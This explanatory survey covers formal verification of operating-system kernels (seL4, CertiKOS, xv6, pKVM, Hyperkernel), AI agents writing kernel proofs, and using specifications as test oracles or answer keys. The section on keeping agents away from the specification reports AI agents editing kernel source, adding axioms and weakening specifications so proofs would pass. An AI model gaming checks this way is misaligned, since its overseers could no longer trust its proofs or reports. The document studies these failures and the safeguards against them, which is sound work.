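| Abstraction function and invariant | 438 lines | 439 lines |
| Functional specification | 124 lines | 445 lines |
| Security and other safety properties | 297 lines | 578 lines |
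| Time to check refinement, depending on compiler settings | 92–138 seconds | 275–309 seconds |
| Time to check the safety properties | 33 seconds | 477 seconds |

The original CertiKOS has about 200,000 lines of specification and proof. In the rebuilt version, an examiner would supply 124 lines of functional specification plus the security properties, and the candidate's author would supply 438 lines besides the code but write no proof.

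Four weeks is still too optimistic an estimate for an outsider. Nelson and colleagues attribute part of the speed to reusing the original designs, code and specifications. Two of the team had worked on the original systems, Ronghui Gu on CertiKOS and Andrew Baumann on Komodo. The group had also spent a year trying to extend its older verifiers to security monitors before switching to Rosette.

Some of the skilled work went into the verifier. Optimised Komodo binaries at first took five times as long to check as unoptimised ones. One team member found the cause and fixed the slowdown in less than a day by adding another shortcut to the verifier. Nelson (2025) reports in *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation* that a later tool, SymFix, can find such shortcuts by automatic search. Serval was one of SymFix's test cases.

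### A fixed target or a starting point

In both rebuilds, the team started from the old specification and rewrote it in Rosette. They report no formal proof connecting the new version to the Coq or Dafny original. Even where a call stayed the same, the claim that the two specifications match depends on people having read both correctly.

Serval required some of the changes, such as the new security theorems, and the processor required others, such as the third level of page tables. The team chose to replace the old formula for process numbers because it leaked information, although Serval could have handled it. An examiner who held the CertiKOS specification fixed would have had to reject this improvement.

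Of the changes to CertiKOS in the first table, only the merged array is clearly invisible to user programs, so it is the only one that tests what a fixed specification is supposed to permit. It seems to have caused little trouble, since the abstraction function reads the abstract state from one array. However, an array of process records is much easier to handle than seL4's derivation tree.

The team did preserve compatibility in a weaker sense. A library provides the old calls, so existing CertiKOS applications only need recompiling. But grading the kernel and the library together against the old specification would not work for a theorem about all user programs, because a program can ignore the library and use the new calls directly.

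An examiner also could not translate seL4's abstract specification into Rosette and get the same automation, because revocation in seL4 is a loop with no fixed bound, which Serval cannot handle. CertiKOS and Komodo had no such loops, although neither was designed for automatic verification. A candidate could perhaps split revocation into many short calls, but that would again change the specification. The project's archived page, UNSAT's *Serval*, lists later uses in just-in-time compilers and flash storage, but no larger kernel.

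### When different people write the code and the specification

In both rebuilds, the same team wrote the final code and the final specification. Nelson and colleagues also tried something closer to grading with Keystone, another RISC-V enclave monitor, which other people were still developing. Keystone had no formal specification, so the team wrote one from its understanding of the design, proved some safety properties of it, and compared it with the code by hand.

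Keystone differed from the specification in two ways. It let an enclave create further enclaves inside itself, which broke the safety property that one enclave must not influence another. It also checked that each enclave's page table was well formed, which the specification did not require because physical memory protection already kept enclaves apart. Keystone's developers accepted both findings, banned nested enclaves and removed the check.

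The nested enclaves were a design flaw, while the extra check was unnecessary but harmless. A result of "does not match" would have been the same for both, so people who understood enclaves had to tell them apart. A separate run of Serval's verifier on Keystone's compiled code, which needed no functional specification, found two more bugs: an oversized shift and a buffer overflow.

### Kernels modelled on seL4

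Several programmers have written new kernels based on seL4's ideas, usually in Rust. A limited search found no kernel from outside the seL4 project with a proof that it refines seL4's abstract specification. The proofs that the project lists for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors apply to its own code. *Rust support in seL4 userspace* (Spinale, 2024) describes the project's official Rust work, which provides libraries, a loader and a system initialiser for programs that run on the existing kernel, and does not rewrite the kernel itself.

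The most detailed recent example is safeL4, a Rust microkernel of 11,688 lines, 15% of them in unsafe Rust. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows seL4's main kernel objects, including threads, untyped memory, message endpoints, and a capability derivation tree. Each node in the tree holds a list of its children, so safeL4 implements something like the child-pointer design considered earlier. The nodes are on a kernel heap, so the extra pointers don't have to fit into seL4's fixed-size slots.

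Xu and colleagues rewrote seL4's benchmark programs in Rust, leaving out virtualisation, and found their kernel, safeL4, 1.91 times as fast as seL4 on average. The benchmarks did not test whether the two kernels give the same results. Xu and colleagues also argue in prose that programs cannot forge or bypass capabilities, that every capability descends from one created at start-up, and that a derived capability never has more rights than its parent. They assume that the Rust compiler, its core libraries and the microkernel's own unsafe code are correct.

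safeL4 cannot be proved to meet seL4's specification as it stands. Its main services run in the same processor mode and address space as the kernel, and the Rust compiler isolates them instead of the hardware doing so. They reach the kernel through function calls, without the kind of kernel entry that seL4's specification describes. Ordinary user programs use POSIX (standard Unix) system calls instead of seL4's, and the scheduler is outside the microkernel. These choices account for much of safeL4's speed, and they show how far a kernel can follow seL4's ideas while providing a different service.

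Smaller projects offer even less evidence. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describes rux as a hobby microkernel in Rust with a capability system similar to seL4's. Its developer last updated it in December 2019, and the entry mentions no proof.

Atmosphere comes closer because it is a new kernel with its own proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of verification tasks for Rust systems code, cites it as a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Li and colleagues. They verified the kernel with Verus, a solver-based tool for Rust. According to Xu and colleagues, the machine-checked proofs cover functional correctness, memory safety and the absence of leaks, but rely on trusted axioms and some trusted low-level code. Atmosphere shows that a Rust kernel can have a functional correctness proof without seL4's Isabelle tools. To grade such a kernel against seL4's specification, somebody would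 have to translate the specification into Verus, or the kernel's proved behaviour into Isabelle, and then justify the translation.

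## Can AI agents supply the missing proofs?

If a kernel is outside Serval's limits, someone has to write its proof. A kernel with its own data structures can reuse little of seL4's proof below the abstract specification, and that part took the seL4 team years. In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents do most of the equivalent work for xv6, the Unix-like teaching kernel, in 102 days.

In some ways xv6 is harder to verify than seL4. It runs on several cores (eight in the proof), allows interrupts during system calls, and contains a file system that must survive power failures. Its programmers did not write it with verification in mind. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions.

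### How the xv6 proof works

The proof is about the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, but it does need a model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took the official formal model of a RISC-V core, written in the Sail language, and added their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures. When the power goes on, the model loads the bytes of the kernel binary into memory and starts the cores.

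Between two instructions on such a machine, an interrupt may arrive, another core may change a variable, or the disk controller may write to memory. The proof avoids going through every possible order of events by using *concurrent separation logic*, in which statements express ownership as well as facts. The statement a ↦ v means that address a holds the value v and that no other part of the proof owns that address. The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate resources.

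Suppose several cores increment a shared counter that a lock protects. The lock is a word at address l, which is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. In simplified form, the invariant for the lock is

∃ v: l ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1),  where P is ∃ n: count ↦ n

While the lock is free, the invariant owns the counter. To take the lock, a core executes an atomic instruction that writes 1 to l and returns the old value. If the old value was 0, the core's proof takes P out of the invariant and owns the counter. If it was 1, the proof gains no ownership and the core tries again. Once its proof owns the counter, the core can load it, add one and store it, and the proof doesn't need to consider the other cores. Releasing the lock puts P back in the invariant.

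Code that uses the wrong lock cannot get the ownership it needs, so its proof cannot be completed. In xv6, the function that cleans up after a finished process changed the record of the process's parent while holding the process's own lock. The proof exposed this bug because a different lock controlled ownership of that record.

A processor never finishes running, so a function's specification guarantees that the processor can safely run forever from the start of the function, provided the caller owns certain resources and can safely continue after the function returns. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a similar statement for arbitrary user code. Whatever its instructions, a user program either stays within the memory its page table allows or enters the kernel through the proper handler. A final *adequacy theorem* turns these guarantees into a statement about the machine model.

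### What the researchers did and what the agents did

The agents, running in Claude Code, wrote 1,266,274 lines of Rocq, and other tools generated the remaining 331,166. The surviving logs contain 6,058 prompts from the two researchers, with a median length of 13 words. In most of them, the researchers asked an agent to finish the proof of a function. The work cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus computer rental.

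The longer prompts dealt with design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification and the shared data had clear invariants. The agents were much worse at choosing abstractions and deciding which part of the proof should own what.

For the file system, the agents first described the contents of the disk byte by byte, so the proof of every system call had to consider what would happen if the power failed and the recovery code replayed that call's particular writes. Their invariants were strong enough to show that the kernel would not crash, but not to connect the bytes on disk to files and directories. The agents could finish the proofs after the researchers made them treat each transaction as a single step from one disk state to the next and write the invariants in terms of files and directories.

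When the researchers did not fully understand a problem, agents sometimes added lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers fixed this by throwing the work away and starting again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each.

Agents could also correct each other's designs. The researchers made the memory model more realistic, so that a core might see another core's writes late. The agent repairing the proof of the disk cache spent about two days revising its plan. Two other agents then reviewed the plan, which went back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

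The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the user program grep. One kernel bug appeared only when two finished proofs were combined. The code that prints debug messages and the code that prints user programs' output each checked whether the console had room and then wrote to it, but they used different locks. Each proof worked alone, but both required ownership of the console, and only one could have it in the final theorem.

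Another bug broke no invariant. The call kill(0) marked an unused process record as killed, so some later process would die as soon as it started. The researchers noticed the bug because an accurate specification of the call would have been strange. They fixed the code, but an agent told to write a specification that fits the code might have written the strange specification instead.

### The console theorem

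The theorem at the top of the proof describes the permitted *traces*, or sequences of power cycles and console characters. Kaashoek and Zeldovich give several examples. The system prints a message that it is starting the shell, and the shell prints a prompt. If the user types `echo again > f`, turns the machine off and on, and types `cat f | grep a`, the output must be `again`. The theorem does not permit `bar` as the output of `echo foo`.

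Some commands lift these restrictions. If the user overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh`, the console may show anything from then on, even after a restart. If the user runs an unverified program with `seccomp`, a command that blocks the program from opening files or killing processes, the console may show anything until the next restart. The kernel's invariants still hold in both cases.

The theorem does not cover information leaks between processes. It requires that anything the system prints is allowed, but it does not require the system to print anything.

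### Could the theorem grade another Unix-like kernel?

The table lists what a reader must understand to know what the theorem means, with the line counts Kaashoek and Zeldovich report.

| Part of the statement | Size | Connection to xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| RISC-V core | 21,212 lines | None, apart from the choice of optional processor features |
| Shared memory, start-up and power | 1,202 lines | Eight cores, and some hardware features that xv6 expects |
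| Console, interrupt and disk hardware | 1,797 lines | Omits some disk requests that xv6 never makes |
| Kernel | 41 KB binary | xv6 itself |
| Initial disk | 37 lines and a 2.0 MB image | xv6's user programs, in xv6's disk format |
| Permitted console traces | 1,591 lines | The messages and command syntax of xv6's programs |

None of these parts mentions xv6's locks, process table or other internal data structures, so an examiner could replace the kernel binary with a candidate's and leave most of the statement unchanged. A candidate with different system calls or a different disk format would also need a new disk image with recompiled user programs.

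The hardware model has some coupling to the original kernel. It leaves certain disk requests undefined, and the theorem requires the kernel never to do anything undefined. A candidate whose disk driver used one of those requests would fail, even if real disks handle it. The model's processor also has no floating-point or vector instructions.

The model can also be too permissive. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 tests to compare it with the emulator QEMU, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Their disk model completed requests in the order the kernel made them, but QEMU sometimes completed them out of order. They changed the model and repaired the driver's proof. If an examiner had already frozen the earlier model for grading, a driver that relied on the order could have passed.

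A bigger problem is that the theorem requires very little. A "kernel" consisting of one instruction that jumps to itself, with interrupts off, would satisfy the theorem because it runs safely forever and never prints anything wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it produces output. An examiner could likewise run the candidate, or require it to eventually respond.

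Even that would not be enough, because a single program could produce only legal console traces by reading a line from the console, recognising the few commands in the theorem, storing the contents of files on the disk and printing the right answers. It would have no processes, memory protection or system calls, and could respond to `seccomp` by doing nothing.

For xv6, the theorem implies a lot about page tables, interrupts and system calls, because xv6 uses them to produce its output. The reader already knows that xv6 is a Unix kernel, but an examiner who receives an unknown binary doesn't know what it is, so a theorem about the console is a poor test of whether the binary is a Unix kernel.

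### System-call specifications as a target

The specifications of xv6's system calls, which are lower in the proof, would make a better test. They describe a process by what its program can observe, including its registers, memory, page permissions, open files, current directory and children. They leave out the page table and the core the process runs on. Proofs about user programs such as the shell rely on these specifications, not on the kernel's code.

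Much of their content is ordinary Unix behaviour. For example, dup copies a file descriptor (the number by which a program refers to an open file). Its specification requires that either the copy gets the lowest unused number or the call returns −1 and changes nothing. Choosing the lowest number is part of the service the kernel provides, since xv6's first process relies on it to set up standard input and output as descriptors 0, 1 and 2.

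xv6 looks up a path such as `/a/b/c` one directory at a time, and another process can change the directories in the meantime. The specification of `open` therefore lets the program's proof use the state of each directory at the moment the kernel looks at it. A kernel that locked the whole path first could presumably meet the same specification by making all its observations at once.

These specifications also have the same weakness as "return any free page or an error". The rule for fork, the call that creates a process, allows it to fail and return −1 without specifying when, so a kernel in which fork always fails would satisfy it. The examiner would have to specify when failure is acceptable, for instance only when memory or process records have run out.

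The specifications refer to resources that the kernel holds for each process, and the proof defines these resources for xv6, so the specifications are not yet a final theorem about an arbitrary kernel. An examiner could perhaps let each candidate supply its own definitions, as it would supply a state relation, and require the rules to hold for every user program. This would resemble the contextual refinement of CertiKOS, but it would take new work because the adequacy theorem for xv6 removes the intermediate specifications from the final statement.

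Kaashoek and Zeldovich also prove that the file system on disk stays consistent through any sequence of crashes. This theorem is less suitable for reuse because it describes xv6's disk format, including its table of free blocks and its link counts, so a kernel that stored files differently could fail to satisfy the theorem even if it were just as safe.

### What another kernel could reuse

Agents wrote 265,349 lines that are not specific to xv6. They include the logic, the rules for RISC-V instructions and the proof about arbitrary user code. A proof about another RISC-V kernel could reuse most of them, though the rules for kernel instructions would need some changes because they track xv6's conventions for locks and interrupts.

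A further 135,960 lines are proofs about user programs. These could be reused if the new kernel met the same system-call specifications and ran the same binaries. Most of the 724,667 lines about the kernel would have to be discarded, including 445,970 lines of proofs about individual functions.

The proof is about xv6's binary, so even a small change to the source moves many addresses and breaks proofs throughout the project. The researchers moved to a new version of the source 26 times, and agents typically repaired the proof in 35 minutes, after two prompts. The longest update took 12.2 hours because a check had been added to the code and its specification had to change too.

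By comparison, a small local optimisation in seL4 used to take two or three days of proof work. But most of the xv6 updates only shifted code around, so they are weak evidence of how much work it would take to replace something like seL4's derivation tree. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it harder to get agents to revise an existing design than to write new specifications and proofs, because the agents tended to fall back on the old design. That is mildly encouraging for an independently written kernel, since most of its proof would be new.

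After finishing in Rocq, the researchers asked an agent to port everything to Lean, another proof assistant. The port needed far less supervision than the original work. The Lean version is about half as long, and Lean checks it about five times as fast. So a candidate's author might be able to move seL4's specification and its proofs out of Isabelle, if the candidate's own proof would be easier in another proof assistant.

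The risk is in translating the definitions that appear in the theorem, because a proof checker cannot verify that a definition still means what it did before. For example, when the Sail model evaluates "A and B", it skips B if A is false, but the tool that translated the model into Lean produced a version that evaluated both. B could therefore change the processor's state when it should not have run. The agent found this mistake during the port, and the researchers fixed the tool.

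### Why existing lemmas are easier than new invariants

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on seL4's own proofs. Its system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. Sledgehammer, the Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic provers, proved 40.3% by itself.

Their system searches for a proof one step at a time:

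1. A small language model, trained on the steps of existing seL4 proofs, suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries them. If it rejects a step because a lemma does not exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names.
3. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any goal that turns out to be false.
4. The search continues from the states that the model considers most promising.
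5. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer tries to finish the 16 best states.

The system also proved more than two thirds of the theorems in parts of seL4 that were missing from its training data. It did worse on long proofs, succeeding about 20% of the time when the human proof had more than ten lines. The theorems it proved therefore account for only 36.2% of the lines of proof in the benchmark. However, the two models that He and colleagues trained have 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, so these figures do not show the limit of much larger models.

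A more basic difference between the benchmark and a new kernel is that the benchmark supplies the theorems. One theorem is that swapping two valid capabilities leaves no dangling references in the kernel's objects. The human proof expands the definition of the swap and applies an existing lemma about writing a single capability. The seL4 team had already decided that "no dangling references" should be an invariant, worked out a version that every operation preserves, and proved the lemmas that make this proof short.

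The child-pointer kernel has none of this for its new tree. Suppose its developer begins with the invariant that every capability's parent pointer agrees with the abstract tree. When the kernel deletes capability A, it walks along A's list of children and changes each child's parent pointer. To prove that the walk misses none of them, the developer needs another invariant, that the list contains every capability whose parent is A. The list must also be free of loops so that the walk ends. The operations that create, copy and move capabilities must now preserve these properties too, so the developer has to reopen any of their proofs that were already finished.

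When such a proof gets stuck, the invariant may be too weak or too strong, or the kernel may be wrong. With a benchmark, the prover can nearly always assume that the statement is true. The agents working on xv6 could not prove that a newly allocated file record was safe from interference by other processes, because a different function had a bug. It marked a record as free before giving up its own reference to it, so another process could allocate the record too early.

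AI agents would therefore help the candidates discussed earlier to different degrees. The C rewrite keeps seL4's data structures and so its invariants, and much of the remaining work is proving many separate statements about functions, which is fairly close to the benchmark's tasks. The child-pointer kernel needs the kind of design work that took repeated attempts and human direction in the xv6 project.

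A solver-based tool such as Verus, which Atmosphere's developers used, can fill in many of the small steps that an agent would have to write in Isabelle or Rocq, but somebody still has to do the hard part, which is finding the invariants. Atmosphere's proof is about Rust code, so unlike the xv6 proof, it does not cover the compiled binary.

### Counting lines of proof

The xv6 project has about 240 lines of Rocq per line of kernel code, while seL4 had about 23 lines of Isabelle per line of C in 2009. These ratios depend heavily on what one counts, so the difference does not mean that proofs by agents take ten times as much work.

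| What is counted | Lines of proof | Lines of code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6, all Rocq files | 1,597,440 | 6,657 | 240 |
| xv6, without generated files | 1,266,274 | 6,657 | 190 |
| xv6, only the part about the kernel | 724,667 | 6,657 | 109 |
| seL4 in 2009, with libraries and generated proofs | 200,000 | 8,700 | 23 |
| seL4, in the round figures of He and colleagues | over 100,000 | about 10,000 | over 10 |

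By March 2026, seL4's ratio had risen to roughly 100, but by then the proofs also covered several processor architectures and security properties.

The proofs also cover different things. seL4's 2009 proof stops at the C code and covers a single core. The xv6 proof covers each machine instruction, along with start-up code, several cores, a disk driver and a file system. The figure of 240 includes proofs about user programs, whose source code is not among the 6,657 lines. But seL4's final theorem relates the whole kernel to an abstract specification, whereas the main xv6 theorem only restricts the console.

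Agents also tend to write longer proofs than people do. In the xv6 project, they often spelled out steps that a person would have left to Rocq's automatic search, because the longer version checks faster. He et al. describe a seL4 theorem about memory faults that a person proved with one compound command and their system proved in 29 steps. Neither length is a good measure of how hard the theorem is.

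Labour is a more useful measure. Two people worked for 102 days, which is less than seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's original proof. But Kaashoek co-created xv6, and both researchers had verified file systems before. A team without that experience would probably need longer, especially for the design decisions that the agents handled badly.

### Keeping agents away from the specification

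An agent that cannot prove a statement may change the statement. While working on the allocation of file records, one agent edited xv6 so that the proof would succeed. The researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to change the official source. On another attempt, an agent added the missing fact as an axiom, and an automatic report on the theorem's axioms exposed it. Early in the project, when each function's specification and proof shared a file, agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier. Putting specifications and proofs in separate files made it clearer to the agents what they were allowed to change.

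A more serious problem lasted longer. The theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the machine started with a fresh disk each time it powered on, so it did not cover the state a crash had left behind. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked whether any work remained unfinished.

An examiner could prevent most of this by keeping the theorem and the hardware model in files that the candidate's agents cannot edit, and by rejecting any proof that uses an unapproved axiom. The agents could still change the kernel, as long as the final proof is about the binary the examiner receives. These measures would not reveal an empty assumption in the examiner's own theorem.

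Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, used a similar division of work for hardware. They designed a processor core that can execute instructions out of order, and agents wrote most of the Rocq proof that it obeys a RISC-V specification that executes them one at a time. The theorem is

∀ n: n · Core + memory ⊑ RISC-V specification

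It covers any number n of cores and programs of any length, but uses an abstract model of memory in place of real caches.

The agents could freely change invariants and helper lemmas, since these do not affect the final statement, but they needed approval to change the agreed specifications or the hardware design. The division between examiner and candidate is almost the same, apart from the rule about the design.

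Lee and Kang's project also comes closer than xv6 to reusing a specification, because they adapted a memory model that Pulte and colleagues had published. The model still needed a program counter, an instruction decoder and rules for communicating with devices. An agent added the program counter and the decoder, and the researchers compared roughly 500 lines of definitions with the original by hand.

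Adding atomic instructions was harder. The agent's first version made each atomic write take effect after all of the core's earlier writes. The real design can make an atomic write visible while an earlier write to another address is still waiting, so a correct processor would have failed. Lee and Kang suggested adapting a rule that the model already used for a different kind of write, and the agent did so.

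Agents also found a mistake in one of the project's intermediate specifications. It left out the state in which a load is about to go to memory, and the agents gave examples of behaviour that it allowed but should have forbidden. They proposed putting the state back, which was the right correction. Under a fixed specification, an examiner would need a way to receive and judge such reports, because agents may also request changes that only make the test easier.

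## Can the specification grade a kernel without a full proof?

Proving a kernel correct takes months and expert direction, even with AI agents. An examiner could reach a verdict with less effort by running the candidate kernel and using the specification as a *test oracle*, a program that decides whether a test's result is right. A wrong result shows that the kernel fails and provides a counterexample, which a failed proof does not. If all the results are right, the examiner knows only that the kernel behaved correctly in those runs.

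### Comparing two kernels call by call

seL4's abstract specification is not directly executable, but the Haskell prototype behind the design specification is an ordinary program. Klein and colleagues connected this prototype to a hardware simulator, derived from QEMU, that executes a user program's instructions. When the program makes a system call or causes a fault, the simulator passes the event to the prototype, which computes the result and updates the program's registers and memory as the real kernel would. The same binaries run on the prototype and on the C kernel. *Running the manual*, by Derrin, Elphinstone and colleagues, describes the combination of simulator and prototype as a reference implementation.

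An examiner might have to rebuild part of this setup. According to the seL4 project's README, the model cannot run without a simulator to feed it events. In *Instructions on using the haskell simulator*, Mundkur (2014) reported building the model but finding neither an executable nor instructions for using it with QEMU.

With a working simulator, the examiner could run one user program on both the model and the candidate, stop after every system call, and compare the program's registers and memory. This requires no knowledge of the candidate's internal data, but it can detect mistakes late. Suppose the child-pointer kernel fails to record that capability C derives from A. The program's registers and memory stay correct until it revokes A and C survives. A test program that never revokes A will not expose the mistake.

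To catch an error immediately, the examiner has to compare the internal data of the model and the candidate. The Haskell model stores the derivation tree as linked lists, as seL4 does, so the examiner needs one function to convert the model's lists into an abstract tree and another to convert the candidate's pointers into the same form. These functions do the same job as the projection Π in seL4's refinement theorem, but they have to run during the test.

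The Haskell model is also too strict as an oracle, because it gives one answer even where the abstract specification allows several. In the toy kernel, comparison with a model that always returned page 1 would wrongly flag an error when the list program returned page 6. The examiner could instead write a checker that decides whether the abstract specification allows a step, given the state before the call, the candidate's answer and the state afterwards. For the toy kernel, it would check that the answer belongs to F and that the new set is F without that page. The checker would then start the next call from the candidate's own state, so their states could not diverge. Each check tests the step condition of forward simulation for one state and one event, whereas a proof covers all states and events.

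### A test oracle for Android's hypervisor

Memarian, Simner and colleagues at Cambridge built an oracle of this kind for pKVM, a *hypervisor* that Google developed for Android, and described it in *Ghost in the Android Shell* (2025). A hypervisor runs beneath operating system kernels and keeps them apart. pKVM protects virtual machines and the Android kernel from each other. It has about 11,000 lines of C and assembly, runs on several cores at once and has shipped since Android 13. Its programmers did not write it with verification in mind. The Cambridge researchers wrote a specification of pKVM's behaviour in C, compiled it into the hypervisor and checked every call against it during tests.

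pKVM enforces isolation through page tables, which are trees in memory. Abstraction functions convert each tree into a plain map from addresses to physical pages and permissions. For each call, a specification function takes the abstract state before the call and computes the state that should follow. For example, when Android asks to share a page with pKVM:

1. The checker records the caller's registers on entry.
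2. pKVM locks Android's page table and its own, and the checker records both as maps.
3. pKVM walks the tables three times, once to check the request and twice to make the changes.
4. The checker records each map again just before pKVM releases its lock, and records the registers on exit.
5. The specification function computes the expected result. If Android is not the page's only owner, the result is a permission error. Otherwise, each map gains one entry and the call returns 0.
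6. The checker compares the expected and recorded states. Any part that the specification function left out must be the same as before the call.

Memarian and colleagues tried to avoid coupling, which they call overfitting. For instance, pKVM adds Android's memory to the page table only when Android first uses it, and sometimes adds more than the page Android used. The abstract state therefore leaves out which of Android's private pages are in the table.

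The specification also doesn't predict when pKVM will run out of memory. The checker reads the actual return code and, for many calls, accepts an out-of-memory error at any time. This is reasonable for a hypervisor that already runs Android, but a candidate could pass the check on those calls by always returning that error. An examiner would therefore have to add tests in which the calls must succeed.

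pKVM's locking design still affects the specification. Several cores can be inside the hypervisor at the same time, so the checker can never safely record the whole state at once. Instead, it records each part when pKVM takes or releases the lock that protects it. When pKVM's developers gave each virtual processor its own lock, the Cambridge team had to divide the abstract state more finely. An oracle for a candidate with different locks would need similar changes. A single-core test against seL4's specification would avoid this problem because the checker could record everything on entry and exit.

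### What the pKVM tests found

The team wrote 41 tests by hand, and these exercised 92% of the lines in the specification functions. The team also built a random tester that made about 200,000 calls an hour, in runs of up to 24 hours. The tester keeps a rough model of who owns which memory, because purely random calls would soon give away memory that the Android kernel was using and crash the machine.

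The project found five bugs in pKVM, including a missing check that would let a malicious Android kernel overwrite memory with zeros. Running the specification revealed only one of the five, a crash that could occur if Android changed its memory mappings while pKVM was handling a page fault. The team found the other four by reading the code closely enough to specify it. Random testing also exposed nine errors in the specification.

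An examiner who reuses an existing specification would lose much of this benefit, since nobody would have to study the candidate's code to write one. However, pKVM had already been through ordinary testing, and a new kernel would probably contain more bugs that an oracle can catch. The work took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 for pKVM itself.

Some bugs are unlikely to show up in any practical number of tests. The first ticket lock in CertiKOS failed only when its 32-bit counter returned to zero. If every call took the lock once, a tester making 200,000 calls an hour would need almost two and a half years to trigger the bug. Testing also cannot show that a call always finishes. The pKVM oracle does not cover devices or side channels.

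The pKVM checker runs inside the hypervisor, so a bug could in principle corrupt the checker's records and go undetected. Memarian and colleagues consider this unlikely. The risk is greater if an AI system wrote the candidate and was trying to pass the test, so an examiner should run the checker outside the candidate, for instance in the emulator.

### The seL4 test suite

seL4 has a test suite, seL4test, and the seL4 documentation explains how to run it on a modified kernel. The test program is the first program that the kernel starts, and it receives all the initial capabilities. It runs most tests in separate processes. Each test performs some actions and compares the result with a value that its author chose in advance. One test, for example, checks that a thread waiting for messages can also receive notifications.

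The seL4 project's design document for the suite gives several reasons why a verified kernel still needs tests. The proofs take many hours to run, while each test should take no more than 10 milliseconds. Tests can also cover hardware and configurations that have no proof, such as multicore ones, and they can reveal a faulty compiler setup or a false assumption behind the proofs. For instance, seL4's original proof left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code, but a fault there that stopped the kernel from starting would make every test fail. Graders should therefore run the tests even on a candidate that has a complete refinement proof.

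Passing a test suite is far weaker evidence than a refinement proof, because each test covers only the situation its author thought of. Before the proof of seL4's C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to x86 had uncovered 16 defects. Klein and colleagues report that verification then uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes. In one place, the code checked for an active interrupt by comparing the interrupt number with zero, although the hardware uses 0xFF to mean that no interrupt is active.

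The comparison is somewhat unfair to testing, because the team planned to verify the C code and so had not tested it in detail. *Experience Report* says that the team could have written a test for each defect found so far, but questions whether it would have thought of those tests beforehand. An oracle partly solves this problem. Nobody has to work out the expected results in advance, so randomly generated programs can serve as tests.

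Tests and code review are also the main evidence for the correctness of SpecOS, a complete operating system built by AI agents. In *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agents worked from about 8,000 lines of structured specification covering what each module does, what it assumes about other modules and how it handles concurrency. SpecOS boots and passes all 70 functional tests, but it has no machine-checked proof. The agents may also revise the specification when a test or review reveals a mismatch. This is sensible during development, but it means the specification is not a fixed standard for grading the result.

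### A specification as an answer key

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *OSVBENCH*, already use a verified kernel's specification for grading, but what they grade is other specifications. Their benchmark, OSV-Bench, is based on Hyperkernel, a research kernel that the solver Z3 can verify automatically. Hyperkernel has two specifications. The *state-machine specification* gives the effect of each system call. The *declarative specification* lists properties that must hold in every state, for instance that a page has a valid owner exactly when it is not free:

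∀ valid page p: valid(owner[p]) ⟺ type[p] ≠ free

The benchmark has 245 tasks, five for each of 49 system calls. A language model receives an English description of the call, its C code, definitions of the kernel's state and some worked examples. It must write the call's state-machine specification as a Python function. In 196 of the tasks, the C code contains one to five bugs that the researchers inserted, so a faithful translation of the code would be wrong.

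To judge an answer, Li and colleagues do not compare its text with the original. Hyperkernel's verifier can check whether a kernel's code does exactly what a specification prescribes on every input. They run it on a collection of kernels, once with the model's specification M and once with the original O. The answer counts as correct if

∀ kernel K in the collection: verify(K, M) = verify(K, O)

This method needs the correct kernel. Suppose O requires the lowest free page and M the highest. A buggy kernel that returns a page without marking it as used fails both, so it doesn't distinguish them. The correct kernel passes O but fails M.

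The declarative specification stays fixed. If the model wrote that too, it could pass by listing properties too weak to detect errors.

Li and colleagues originally tested 12 models, and the best, Doubao-1.5-pro, scored 55.10%. They also tried five models without worked examples, and all five scored zero. Bugs in the C code usually lowered the scores, perhaps because models copied the faulty behaviour into the specification.

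*BODHI* (Chang and Li, 2026) reports much better results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.69% with a standard prompt and 96.73% with a 519-line guide to translating Hyperkernel's C code into specifications. For example, the guide explains that page-table entries for devices contain byte addresses, while ordinary x86 entries contain page numbers.

Chang and Li wrote the guide after studying the original specifications, which are the answer key. They argue that it contains only general rules and no complete solutions. Still, it has a category devoted to Hyperkernel's message-passing calls, and on three of those calls Claude Opus 4.6 went from failing every task to passing them all. The lower score therefore probably better predicts how the model would do on an unfamiliar kernel.

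Neither score measures how well a model could write a kernel to meet a given specification. OSV-Bench supplies the kernel's data structures and invariants, so the model does not have to find a state relation or invariants for a new design. The scoring also requires one exact behaviour, so a specification that sensibly left a choice open would fail.

An examiner could reverse the benchmark by fixing both specifications and asking a model to write the C code. The verifier already rejects kernels with inserted bugs. New code that kept Hyperkernel's data structures would need no handwritten proof. If the structures differed, someone would have to write a new mapping to the specification's state and probably new invariants, as in the solver-based rebuilds of CertiKOS and Komodo.

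### Partial credit

OSV-Bench gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Chang and Li point out that a specification with one mishandled edge case gets the same score as one that is entirely wrong. The percentage of lemmas or system calls proved would give an examiner a finer scale for an unfinished kernel proof, but it would not measure how correct the kernel is, because the proofs of different calls rely on the same invariants.

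For each call i, the author proves a statement of the form

I(s) ∧ (s, t) ∈ C(i) ⟹ I(t) ∧ correctᵢ(s, t)

If the invariant I holds before call i, it holds afterwards and the call has the right effect. This statement guarantees nothing about call i if another call has broken I.

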